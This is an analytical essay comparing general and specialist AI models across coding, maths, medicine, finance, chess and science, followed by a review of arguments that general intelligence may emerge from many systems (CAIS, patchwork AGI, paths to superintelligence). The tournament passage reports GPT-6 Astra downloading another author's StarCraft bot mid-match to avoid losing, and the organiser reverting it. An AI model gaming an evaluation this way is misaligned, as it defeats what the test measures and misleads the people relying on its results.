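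The newer general model, o3, scored 396 with 50 submissions. It wrote only about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had developed its own method of checking its work, which was to write a slow but simple program for some problems and compare its answers with those of its faster solution.

Specialising o1 worked very well, but o3 was still the better choice for a buyer. o3's breadth may not explain its advantage, because OpenAI had given it much more reinforcement learning, including on code. The same hand-built strategy might also have raised o3's score, but OpenAI didn't test a specialised version of it. OpenAI tested o3 after the contest, but reports that the model's training data ended before the contest and that a search found no leaked problems.

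Hand-built strategies remain useful for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) brought gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to gold level at the 2025 olympiad by generating many programs, clustering them by behaviour and ranking them. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that specialised training raised another model's single-attempt score from 130 to 291. Five rounds of correction at test time then raised it to 468, above the gold threshold of 438. As with o1-ioi, test-time methods added more to the score than specialised training did.

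### Mathematics

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. DeepMind's mathematicians had first translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems needed up to three days for some problems, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

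A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points on the 2025 problems, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the human time limit. The problems were different from the previous year's, so the seven extra points are weak evidence of greater skill. Succeeding without the translators and extra days is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on how hard the problems were.

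Specialists remained competitive, however. Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems in 2025. In April 2026 it led six models on ArXivLean, a benchmark from the MathArena project, with 17%, according to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. General models have since advanced a great deal. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI claims 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The two percentages can't rank Astra against Aristotle, because a FrontierMath problem has a definite final answer that a program can check, while Lean requires a complete formal proof.

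Calling AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof "specialised" is also only partly accurate. The first contained a language model based on Google's general-purpose Gemini, and the second combined a pretrained language model with the learning method behind AlphaZero. Much of the progress in specialist systems came from improvements in general models.

### Medicine

In the first well-known medical comparison, the general model outscored the specialist. In 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model tuned for medicine, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions modelled on the US licensing exam. Later that year, Microsoft researchers reached 90.2% with GPT-4, without any medical tuning. Their method, Medprompt, found solved examples similar to each question, added reasoning that GPT-4 had written for them, then asked the question several times with the options reordered and took a vote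 among the answers. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites Medprompt as evidence that prompting alone can match or exceed medical fine-tuning. The vote required several runs of the model per question, and the accuracy figure doesn't reflect this extra computation.

Two studies from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence, a tool that answers physicians' questions from the medical literature. In *Nature Medicine*, Eric Oermann and colleagues at the hospital system NYU Langone compared OpenEvidence and another clinical tool, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the team used 500 questions from two public tests, with a panel of three AI models as judges. After peer reviewers objected that general models train on the answers to such tests, the team added 100 questions based on real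 queries from physicians and had three of twelve blinded physicians rate each response. The general models did better on all three of the study's measures.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the reverse. They took 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence and had 149 practising physicians compare pairs of anonymous answers within their own specialty. The other answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search switched on. The main measure was the win difference:

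$$\text{win difference} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

OpenEvidence scored +25% on accuracy, compared with about −2% each for Claude and Gemini and −21% for GPT-5.5. Its lead was even larger on source quality, where it scored +39%. Ties were common. When physicians compared its accuracy directly with GPT-5.5's, they preferred OpenEvidence 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 15%, and rated the rest about equal.

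Each study took its real questions from one of the competitors, and that competitor won. Feng and colleagues point out that the NYU team's questions came from a business version of ChatGPT. When they repeated their own test with questions from HealthBench, one of the public tests the NYU team had used, OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, but by 14% instead of 25%. So the source of the questions probably explains some but not all of the disagreement. The NYU physicians also all worked at one institution and scored each answer separately, whereas those in the second study compared answers side by side.

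Both studies have also faced questions about conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence accused the NYU researchers of hiding a plan to build a competing product, and Oermann replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests. In the second study, OpenEvidence collected the data and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers works for the company. Of the 12,000 physicians it emailed, only 1.2% completed the evaluation. Answer length also mattered. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and every system won more comparisons on accuracy than it lost when its answer was longer.

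OpenEvidence therefore has a fair claim to be better at the reference questions its users ask, though not necessarily at medicine as a whole. Adam Rodman, a physician and researcher who took no part in either study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up drug doses but a general model for tricky cases. Both studies rated answers, not patients' health, so neither can show which kind of tool leads to better care.

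Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the same comparisons as the physicians. The models mostly agreed with the physicians about the best system but differed on the others, and GPT-5.5 rated its own accuracy far more favourably than the physicians did. So replacing the physicians with AI judges would not have made the ranking more reliable.

Smaller tests have also had mixed results. *Battle of the Bots* tested 15 tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections and ranked OpenEvidence and Microsoft's general-purpose Copilot first, with ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro close behind. *GastroGPT* reports that blinded experts gave its namesake model, customised for gastroenterology, 8.3 out of 10, compared with 5.6 to 7.8 for general models. But the cases were simulated, and the general models were from an earlier generation.

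Comparisons between open models help to separate the effect of medical training from other factors. *Medmarks* compares several medical models with the general models they were built on and finds gains on most of its datasets. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) measures improvements of about 17% and 20% for two small models over their bases, but Qwen3-8B, a small general model without medical tuning, has the best average in that study. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests the critical reading of medical papers, applied McNemar's test to pairs of medical and general models and found a significant difference in only one pair.

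Scale can outweigh the benefits of specialisation. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical test designed to exclude questions found in training data, GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of every specialised model. The medical model MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model that the paper assumes is larger. Medical training seems to make up for some of the difference in size, which is useful to a hospital that must run a model on its own computers.

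### Finance

Bloomberg's specialist model, much like Med-PaLM 2, was overtaken by a general one. In March 2023 Bloomberg presented BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on roughly equal amounts of general text and financial text, the latter from an archive few rivals could match. Within months, researchers from Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan ran GPT-4 on several of the same tests. On questions that require calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT kept a small lead at the much narrower task of picking out names of people, places and organisations in financial documents.

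A test of invoice processing suggests that the strongest general model is not always the safe choice. The World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026) describes how a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built agents to resolve errors in a large company's supplier invoices. The most expensive configuration resolved 91% of 44 test invoices without human help, a budget one resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one resolved all of them. Every failure occurred in spotting duplicates, where the strongest model gave hedged answers on borderline matches that a weaker model flagged outright.

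These percentages correspond to 40, 42 and 44 invoices. The best and worst configurations therefore differ by the 4–0 result that would occur by chance one time in eight. Even the perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6.6%, since a system with that rate would process 44 invoices without a failure 5% of the time. The test gives a company good reason to try cheaper models, but none of the configurations used a model tuned for invoices, so it doesn't show whether a financial specialist would have done better.

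### Where specialists still lead

Chess has the widest measured gap. *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026), a report on a personal website, puts the chess program Stockfish at about 3,650 on a rating list for computers. chessbenchllm converts Gemini 4 Carbon's rating to about 2,130 on the international federation's scale for humans, with only 13 games behind it. The scales don't match exactly, but they are good enough for a rough estimate. In the Elo system, a player with rating $R_A$ should score on average

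$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

points per game against a player with rating $R_B$. At a deficit of 1,500 points, this comes to about one point in 5,600 games.

The gap doesn't come from the type of network. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports a rating of about 2,630 for a chess-trained model that uses Llama, an ordinary language-model design. Training data seem to matter more than general ability. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, from 2023, is rated 1,643 in chessbenchllm's table, more than a thousand points above any setting of GPT-5.5, which is far more capable in most other respects.

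But general models are gaining on the weaker specialists. Fifteen of the table's entries for general models now rank above Maia-1900, a network that imitates the play of human club players. Their chess results don't predict how they do at other games, however. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran tournaments with models available in February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at chess but lost money at poker, while GPT-5.2 won at poker and came fourth at chess.

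Specialist models for protein structure prediction compete mainly with each other. In the CASP contest, held every two years, research groups predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can have trained on the answers. At CASP16 in 2024, the leading methods for proteins were based on AlphaFold. The chatbot in the earlier example sends a sequence to AlphaFold, so it doesn't narrow the specialists' lead over general models.

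Weather forecasting has a similar history. Google DeepMind's GenCast learned from four decades of reconstructed global weather data. In a paper published in December 2024, it was more accurate than the leading physics-based ensemble forecast on 97% of 1,320 measures. Both systems were specialists, one a learned model and the other a physics simulation. Microsoft's Aurora, published in 2025, is limited evidence in favour of breadth. It first learned from many kinds of atmospheric data and, with extra training for each task, beat operational systems at forecasting air pollution, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical cyclones. Aurora is broad only by the standards of earth science, but its designers used the same training approach as the builders of general language models.

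Small models can also outperform general models at narrow jobs that a company repeats millions of times, such as sorting messages or extracting dates from contracts. In 2024 Predibase fine-tuned ten small open models on each of 31 tasks and found that they beat GPT-4 by ten points on average. Predibase sells fine-tuning, and GPT-4 was only prompted, not trained on the tasks. General models have improved a great deal since then, so the ten-point gap is out of date. The comparison still shows that a few thousand labelled examples of the exact task can greatly improve a small model.

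### When a general model uses a specialist

A general model can use specialist tools instead of having to outperform them. In 2023, researchers built ChemCrow by connecting GPT-4 to eighteen chemistry tools, and human chemists rated its work above that of GPT-4 alone. In chess, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes earlier work in which a language model combined with a search procedure reached grandmaster level while examining far fewer positions than engines usually do. Whether such results should be attributed to the general model or to the added tools and search depends on what the test was supposed to measure.

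*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives general models an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War. GPT-6 Astra did best, but its programs won only 7% of their games against the three strongest bots written by humans. One of those three was Stardust, created by Bruce Nielsen in 2020. During one match in the autumn 2026 tournament, Astra's bot was losing to human-made opponents and then downloaded Stardust, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Модель GPT-6 Astra скачала чужого бота во время турнира StarCraft* (2026). The organiser, Kai McPheeters, restored Astra's original program. He was right, because the tournament tests how well models write bots. If the aim had been to win at StarCraft by any available means, finding and running Stardust would have been a very good solution.

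Where the combination is legitimate, the tester should run each part alone as well as both together. Suppose biologists ask 100 questions about proteins. A general model answers 40 correctly by itself, a structure predictor answers none because it can't read the questions, and together they answer 90. Removing the predictor costs 50 answers and removing the general model costs 90, which adds up to more than the 90 there were. Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this double counting by averaging each part's contribution over the orders in which the parts could join:

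$$\text{general model: } \tfrac{1}{2}(40 + 90) = 65, \qquad \text{predictor: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 50) = 25$$

A buyer instead needs to know how much each component improves the score over an alternative. If a short script that recognises protein names and fills in the predictor's input form would get 85 answers right, the general model adds only five correct answers. The buyer can test the specialist the same way, by replacing it with the next-best tool and measuring how far the score falls. The results can change with the questions, since the script may fail when a biologist asks something unusual.

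### What predicts the winner

The contests differ in ways that make their outcomes fairly predictable:

| Task | Main data | How to score an attempt | Need for outside knowledge | Ahead at the last test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Board positions | Result of the game | None | Specialist |
| Protein structure | Sequences and coordinates | Measured structure | Little | Specialist |
| Weather | Grids of measurements | The weather that followed | Little | Specialist |
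| One repeated labelling job | Short texts | Labelled past cases | Little | Small tuned model (2024) |
| Contest programming | Text and code | Hidden tests | Some | General model |
| Olympiad mathematics | Text | Graders or a proof checker | Some | Level in 2025 |
| Clinical reference questions | Text | Physicians' judgement | A great deal | Disputed |

The kind of data a task uses is the best single guide to whether a general model or a specialist will do better. General models learn mostly from text and code, so they start with an advantage on tasks in that form. They have no such advantage with atomic coordinates or air pressure, and developers can design a specialist's network around the structure of the data.

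Exact scoring favours specialists less reliably than it seems to. It gives a specialist unlimited practice, as in chess, but general models can practise against the same scorer, as o3 did with programming. Such practice favours the specialist mainly when the task is closed, meaning that nothing outside it helps. Chess is unusually favourable to specialists because reading does not improve a chess program, whereas a contest programmer has to understand a problem statement and may need an idea from another branch of mathematics.

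A general model has the advantage when a task requires outside knowledge, unless the specialist has better sources. The two are closely matched on clinical reference questions because physicians want both medical reasoning, which general models do well, and authoritative sources, which the specialist OpenEvidence has organised for them.

When even rare errors are a serious problem, a specialist has an advantage if its design prevents them, as when a chess program can choose only from a list of legal moves. Being specialised does not by itself prevent errors. A proof checker can protect a general model just as well as a specialist, because it rejects wrong proofs regardless of which system wrote them.

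A bank could expect a small tuned model to do better at detecting card fraud, because it can learn from millions of numerical records with known outcomes. For answering customers' letters that dispute a charge, the same department should try a general model first, because the replies require knowledge of the law, the merchant's terms and ordinary language, and an employee can read each draft before it is sent.

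## Weighing the argument that general ability will come from many systems

Some researchers expect general intelligence to emerge from a collection of systems before any single system has it. A bank, for example, could start with one system that detects card fraud and another that answers letters, then keep adding systems until together they did every job at the bank. Others think that one broad system will become generally intelligent first and make most of the rest unnecessary.

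### One project or a whole economy

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued about this at length on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a program able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next. He also thought a few good insights might put one small project far ahead of everyone else, because human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet humans build rockets.

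Hanson answered from economic history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. He expected machine intelligence to speed up growth again, but thought a great many firms would share in it. Most innovations are small, and firms copy and sell them, so a project that gets most of its tools from others can't easily outgrow all those others combined. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which demonstrated the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968 and planned to use its own tools to build better ones. The tools spread widely, but the laboratory didn't pull ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools hadn't changed their users' brains, so the feedback was too weak to count.

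Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how much of intelligence is a compact design and how much is a huge stock of learned detail, and about whether a project can keep its gains to itself. In language models, one fairly simple network design turned out to work for an enormous range of tasks, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But it works only after training on a vast amount of human writing, and rival companies keep catching up with each other, both of which fit Hanson's view.

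In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the many-systems idea collective superintelligence, a large number of lesser intellects whose joint performance across many general fields far exceeds that of anything that exists today. Firms and scientific communities are weak versions of it. Such a collective does best on problems that split into parts its members can solve in parallel and check separately. Bostrom contrasted it with quality superintelligence, a mind that surpasses ours as ours surpasses that of chimpanzees, who could not prove a theorem however many of them shared the work.

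### Services that build services

The most detailed account of how a collection of systems could become general is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which presents a model called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary with the same title, defines a service as an AI system that does a particular task within set limits on its output, resources and time. A translation system is a service even if it contains a lot of information about history and chemistry, because it uses that information only to translate and stops when the text ends.

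Drexler starts by assuming that AI will gradually speed up and automate all human tasks. Developing AI consists of human tasks, so AI will gradually automate that too. When he wrote in 2019, programs were already searching for better network layouts and training procedures, although people still had to define what the programs searched through. Better AI then speeds up the development of still better AI, without any program having to rewrite itself. Yudkowsky placed this feedback inside one machine, while in Drexler's account it runs through a whole research process, with many separate tools and, at least at first, many people.

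The collection is general because some of its services build new services. Suppose a museum wants to date pottery from photographs, and no existing service can do it. One service works out what the curator wants and asks which periods matter. Others design, train and test a new one, then monitor it in use and upgrade it. The collection can then date pottery, though none of its earlier services has changed. Drexler treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so in his view the collection was already general before the curator made the request.

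A collection this large also needs a way to find the right service. Drexler proposes representing tasks and services as points in a shared mathematical space, so that similar ones lie close together. A request goes to the nearest suitable service or, if there is none, to the services that develop new ones. CAIS therefore doesn't need someone to step in whenever a new kind of task comes up, as collections of narrow systems usually do.

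Drexler also separates development from use. A car company can gather driving data from its whole fleet, train an improved driving system centrally, test it and send it to every car, so no car has to learn on the road. Humans learn and act with the same brain, but he thinks this feature of organisms is a poor guide to engineering.

### The case for one broad learner

Shah expected services to come first for any particular task, and more integrated systems to replace them as computing power, data and model capacity grew. His reason was end-to-end training, in which a developer trains a whole system on its final results instead of building each part for a job specified by a person. A speech recogniser built from separate parts might turn sound into phonemes and then phonemes into words. The first part passes on only phonemes, so the second can't use a hesitation in the speaker's voice to help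 identify a word. A single network trained on finished transcripts can keep any information that helps.

Drexler replied in emails that Shah published with his permission. He thought an "illusion of simplicity" makes a single agent seem more flexible and efficient. A diagram with one box labelled "AGI" looks simpler than one with fifty services, but the box must contain machinery to do all the same work. He is right about the diagrams, but it doesn't follow that the fifty services will work as well, because training can produce complicated machinery that no engineer would have known how to design.

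A commenter on Shah's summary described a middle course, in which translation, autocorrection and text classification could all use one shared language service and send back their errors to improve it. Shah agreed that this was possible, but expected the shared service to become harder for people to interpret and more tightly integrated with the services around it. At some point the collection would become a single model used for several tasks.

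Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, doubted that complex tasks divide so neatly into separate services. To write his critique, he needed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations, essays and much of what he already knew, and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would form that understanding and pass it to another that wrote the essay. A general system might well have modules, but he expected a system that learned its own divisions to outperform one whose divisions people had to specify or even understand. If any useful piece of computation counts as a service, so does each lobe of the human brain, and the term is too broad to be very informative.

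His most important objection is about learning speed. People use most of the same faculties for most tasks. If many services need those faculties too, putting them in one system is more efficient, and more efficient still if that system can learn new tasks without retraining. In the museum's case, the curator would show a general model a few dozen labelled photographs and start using it the same afternoon, while the collection of services was still designing one for pottery.

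Drexler could reply that a collection can include a very fast learner, since he treats the ability to learn as one more capability that a service can provide. But this makes CAIS hard to refute, because the system would still count as a collection even if the fast learner could do nearly everything the collection does, in which case the generality would belong to that one member. One can test for this by giving each member the full range of tasks, with the same tools and data, and seeing whether any of them can handle them all alone.

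Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion of Shah's summary, argued that some services would need a general reasoner anyway. A service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be has few past examples to learn from, and they differ greatly. A reasoner good enough for that job could replace many of the narrow services. Dai also asked what would stop someone from connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and giving both access to the internet. Shah thought Drexler would not call the result an AGI agent, a term Drexler reserves for a tightly integrated system aimed at a long-term goal. However, developers now sell similar systems as agents.

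These critics conceded quite a lot. Ngo broadly accepted that services might replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly all of them. For example, a program might learn to imitate lawyers from court documents well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as they do. But he expected unified agents to overtake the services later.

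### How CAIS has aged

Drexler's report appeared only weeks before OpenAI presented GPT-2, an early large language model, and it doesn't discuss models of that kind. Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, considers this its main omission. He had read the report as describing a world where developers train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy, starting with the cheapest, though he allows that Drexler may not have intended this. In practice, developers train a foundation model once on very broad data and adapt it to each task with a little extra computation.

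The saving can be enormous. If training from scratch costs $S$ per task, a foundation model costs $F$, and each adaptation costs $a$, then $n$ tasks cost

$$nS \ \text{ separately, or } \ F + na \ \text{ with a shared model.}$$

Barnett imagines that adequate performance takes $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Suppose $S$ and $F$ both equal that figure and an adaptation takes $10^{21}$. A thousand separate models would then need about 900 times as much computation as one shared model with a thousand adaptations. The saving is smaller for tasks that a small network can learn, but Ngo's point about shared faculties has proved right for anything that requires broad knowledge.

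In 2023 Drexler reviewed his report and conceded much of this. He had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but a single technology could now translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He had also argued that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He admitted that language models had weakened that argument significantly, though not decisively, and had made general agents more directly accessible than he had thought. He still held that his abstract model fitted events well, because companies adapt general models to particular roles by fine-tuning and prompting, and he argued that generality makes such specialisation easier.

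| What CAIS led readers to expect | What has happened |
| --- | --- |
| AI tools speed up AI research step by step | Largely correct |
| A system can use its skills without continuing to learn | Correct for most language models, whose parameters stay fixed in use |
| Separate systems provide separate services | Mostly wrong, since one model provides many |
| A general agent is harder to build than equally capable services | Much weaker, since a model, a loop and some tools make an agent |
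| Complex work goes to coordinated parts with narrow roles | Partly correct, but the parts are often copies of one model |

The point in the last row led to a long argument in the comments on Barnett's essay. Barnett credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. A commenter replied that all copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and nearly the same values, with no factions among them, so in the sense that matters there were only a handful of AIs. On this view, Yudkowsky had been right, and Drexler and Hanson wrong. Barnett answered that the copies didn't plan or act together, so they hardly formed a unit, and that each was a bounded service of the kind Drexler had described.

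Both descriptions of GPT-4 were accurate, because the commenter was counting trained models and Barnett was counting separate actors. The number of trained models matters more for explaining where general ability comes from. A thousand copies of a model that can do ten jobs are evidence that one model can do ten jobs, however many customers they serve at once. Another commenter recalled Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole collection of services on one floor of DeepMind's building. The concentration of AI in a few companies therefore doesn't count against CAIS either.

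### Generality as a specialised role

Drexler (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, admits that he had no idea how strong and general language models would become. In his revised picture, large models have the central role of interpreting requests, keeping track of the context and directing the work, while many smaller models supply depth in particular fields. Generality becomes a specialised role, like that of a prime contractor who builds an aircraft from parts made by other firms.

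He supports this with an argument about training. The computation $C$ needed to train a model grows with its number of parameters $N$ times the amount of training data $D$. Developers get the best results by increasing the two together, so

$$C \propto N \times D, \qquad D \propto N, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad C \propto N^2.$$

A model a tenth the size costs a hundredth as much to train. The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters would pay for 100 models with 50 billion each. Together they would have ten times as many parameters, and Drexler concludes that they could hold ten times as much information.

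The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if the models store different things. Every specialist also has to understand language, follow instructions and know some basic facts about the world. Suppose this common core took up nine tenths of each small model. Counted once, the core would take 45 billion parameters. Adding 5 billion for each of the hundred models gives a total of 545 billion, hardly more than the single large model has. If the core took up only half of each model, the total would be about 2.5 trillion and the argument would be strong. Nobody has a good general measurement of the core's share.

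Drexler attributes the continued popularity of large models partly to a division of expertise. Cardiologists can judge a cardiology model but usually can't build one, and engineers at AI companies have the opposite problem, so training one model on everything has been easier. He expects AI assistants to help cardiologists build their own. He also expected that companies would already be reorganising around coordinated systems, but he based this on an AI-written digest of industry news that he had not checked, and he warned readers not to cite its details.

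His best concrete case is Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a language model draws on 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. The combined system can do far more than any of its parts alone. But most of those parts return results without making decisions, like AlphaFold when a chatbot calls it. Biomni is therefore good evidence that general models benefit from specialised tools, but much weaker evidence that general ability comes from a network of agents.

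### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues proposed in December 2025 that AGI may first appear as a patchwork, a network of agents that each fall short of general intelligence but have different strengths. The agents would pass each task to whichever one had the best skill or tool for it, and split up tasks that no single agent could complete. AGI in this sense is more "a state of affairs" than an entity, a mature economy of agents in which people mainly direct and check the work.

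A simple calculation shows when this could happen. Take the ten faculties on which Burnell and colleagues propose to compare AI with people, and suppose each agent has a 70% chance of matching the typical adult on each one, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{one agent has all ten}) = 0.7^{10} \approx 3\%,$$

$$P(\text{five agents cover all ten}) = (1 - 0.3^5)^{10} \approx 98\%.$$

The chance that at least one of the five is general alone is only about 13%, so the patchwork would very probably come first. But this depends on the agents having different gaps. If they are copies of one model and all have poor long-term memory, five of them cover no more than one does, and the chance that they are general together falls from 98% to 3%. A common origin may keep agents from working at cross purposes, but it hinders the growth of general ability.

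Real networks lie somewhere in between. General models from different companies have different strengths. In the game tournaments of February 2026, for example, the chess winner lost money at poker. The scaffolding around each model can widen these differences. The calculation also assumes that agents can combine faculties perfectly by delegating, but Ngo's essay is a reminder that some work needs memory, knowledge and judgement at the same time.

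The example from Tomašev and colleagues, in which four agents produce a financial report together, is less convincing on a close look. One agent contributes access to a search engine, and another contributes permission to run programs. If the orchestrator had both tools, the only skill it would still lack is extracting figures from financial documents. If it could learn that too, it could write the report alone. The example shows what happens when people distribute tools unevenly, which is common in business, but it provides little evidence about the limits of a single model.

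The argument from dispersed knowledge is stronger. Friedrich Hayek pointed out in 1945 that much useful knowledge is local and temporary, and that prices let people act on it without anyone collecting it all. For example, a repair company's agent may have data on which mechanic is free this afternoon, and a factory's agent may have data on how long the factory can run without a pump. The agents can agree on an appointment and a price without opening their records to each other. A more intelligent model owned by a third company couldn't do the same, because it wouldn't have the data.

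Whether such a network grows dense enough to matter depends on the cost of connecting agents. Suppose agent A can complete a task worth $v$ with probability $p_A$, and agent B with probability $p_B$. It pays A's owner to delegate if

$$v\,(p_B - p_A) > c,$$

where $c$ is the extra cost of finding B, explaining the job, paying for it and checking the result. If the task is worth $10 and the probabilities are 70% and 90%, delegation pays as long as it costs less than $2. Tomašev and colleagues therefore regard common protocols such as MCP and A2A as possibly no less important than the skills of the agents themselves. With high integration costs the network stays sparse. If costs fell close to zero, it could become complex very quickly, though earlier technologies such as electricity at first lowered measured productivity while firms reorganised around them.

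The change might be gradual, as agents accumulate skills, or sudden, if someone added a much better orchestrator to a network that already had the skills. The network might not need an orchestrator if agents could find each other and buy the skills they lacked. It could also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals, coordinated the work and hired a person only to inspect a boiler or give a narrow expert opinion.

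### Recognising it

A company can test a single model before releasing it, but a patchwork of agents may have no release date. Tomašev and colleagues propose recognising general intelligence in a patchwork when its agents routinely solve tasks together that none can solve alone, over a range broad enough to meet some standard of generality. To see this coming, observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete and how often new partnerships produce new kinds of ability. They could also map which agents communicate and look for small groups with stable, heavy traffic, which might act as lasting "intelligence cores". Tomašev and colleagues also suggest watching trends, since there may be no clear threshold.

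Comparing the network with its individual members is the right place to start, but testers should give each member the tools and records available to the whole network. Otherwise, the financial report would count as a sign of collective intelligence when individual members only lacked the permissions to produce it. Testers should also compare the network with the best model outside it. A group of cheap agents might outperform all its members and still be worse than a frontier model working alone, in which case the network wouldn't be the first AGI.

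Heavy traffic between agents is a weaker sign. A bank's payment agent might exchange millions of messages a day with a fraud-checking agent without either gaining a new ability, and two agents could solve an important problem with a few short messages.

### What stronger single models change

Tomašev and colleagues supported their case by citing the limits of single agents, including that most models had time horizons below three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. By May 2026, METR, the research group behind the measure, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considered its own test tasks too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

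If failures occur at a constant rate, an agent with time horizon $h$ completes a task of length $t$ with probability $2^{-t/h}$. An agent with a three-hour horizon would finish a twelve-hour job about 6% of the time, and one with a sixteen-hour horizon about 59%. Splitting the job among four of the weaker agents doesn't help by itself, because each would complete its three-hour part half the time, and all four would succeed only about 6% of the time ($0.5^4$). If someone can check each part and allow up to three attempts, each part succeeds 87.5% of the time and the whole job about 59%, the same as for the stronger agent. So a network of weak agents can make up for short horizons on work that is easy to divide and check. A single weak agent could do the same, more slowly, by working through the parts in turn and retrying any that fail.

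Better single models also make delegating less valuable. In the ten-dollar example, if agent A improves from 70% to 88% while B stays at 90%, delegating is worth at most 20 cents instead of $2. Integration costs would have to fall by nine tenths to keep the network as attractive as before. Specialists also improve, and many are adapted from general models, so the gap may not close. But for the patchwork to arrive first, connecting agents has to get easier at a faster rate than single agents get broader, and in 2026 single agents have been improving very quickly.

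The hypothesis hasn't been refuted, because long software tasks measure endurance in one field, not breadth. A model can work for sixteen hours and still have a poor memory of what it did last month. But developers can often fill such a gap with a component that isn't an agent, which weakens the case for the patchwork. For example, attaching a memory store to one model produces a single agent with a better memory.

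The arguments from private knowledge and price mostly still hold as models get stronger. The factory still won't show its records to everyone, and a cheap agent is still good enough for many jobs. These arguments concern who may do a task and what it costs, so they are good reasons to expect an economy with many agents, but they don't explain how general ability first arises. A patchwork now looks less likely to be the first AGI than it did in December 2025, but about as likely as it did then to be the way most AI work gets done.

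### Collectives after AGI

Six months later, some researchers at the same company placed the collective at a later stage. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider what happens once human-level AGI exists. They describe artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and discuss four routes to it. Developers could scale up AGI, find a new approach to AI, let ASI emerge from very large groups of agents, or use AI to improve AI repeatedly. These routes could run in parallel.

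Matija Franklin worked on both papers, and they are compatible. The patchwork hypothesis is about incomplete agents supplying abilities the others lack. In a collective of AGIs, each member is already general, so its members don't need to make up for each other's weaknesses, and the group can gain from numbers, speed and division of labour. Progress in single models therefore makes the patchwork route less necessary and a collective of AGIs more powerful.

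Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing hardware gets about 1.5 times better per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become 3 times more efficient. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. At that rate, it would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years, enough in principle to run more copies of an AI system than there are people for each copy running today. Even if spending stayed flat, they expect the computing cost of a fixed piece of work to fall at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion now would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

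They treat these figures as extrapolations with wide margins of error. More advanced models may need much more computation per copy, and companies may spend the extra capacity on research instead. Bostrom's distinction between collective and quality superintelligence suggests another limit. Ten billion copies can try ten billion approaches to a problem, but if solving it takes an idea that none of them can form, adding more copies won't help. The copies would first have to build a better model, which is the kind of automated research Drexler describes.

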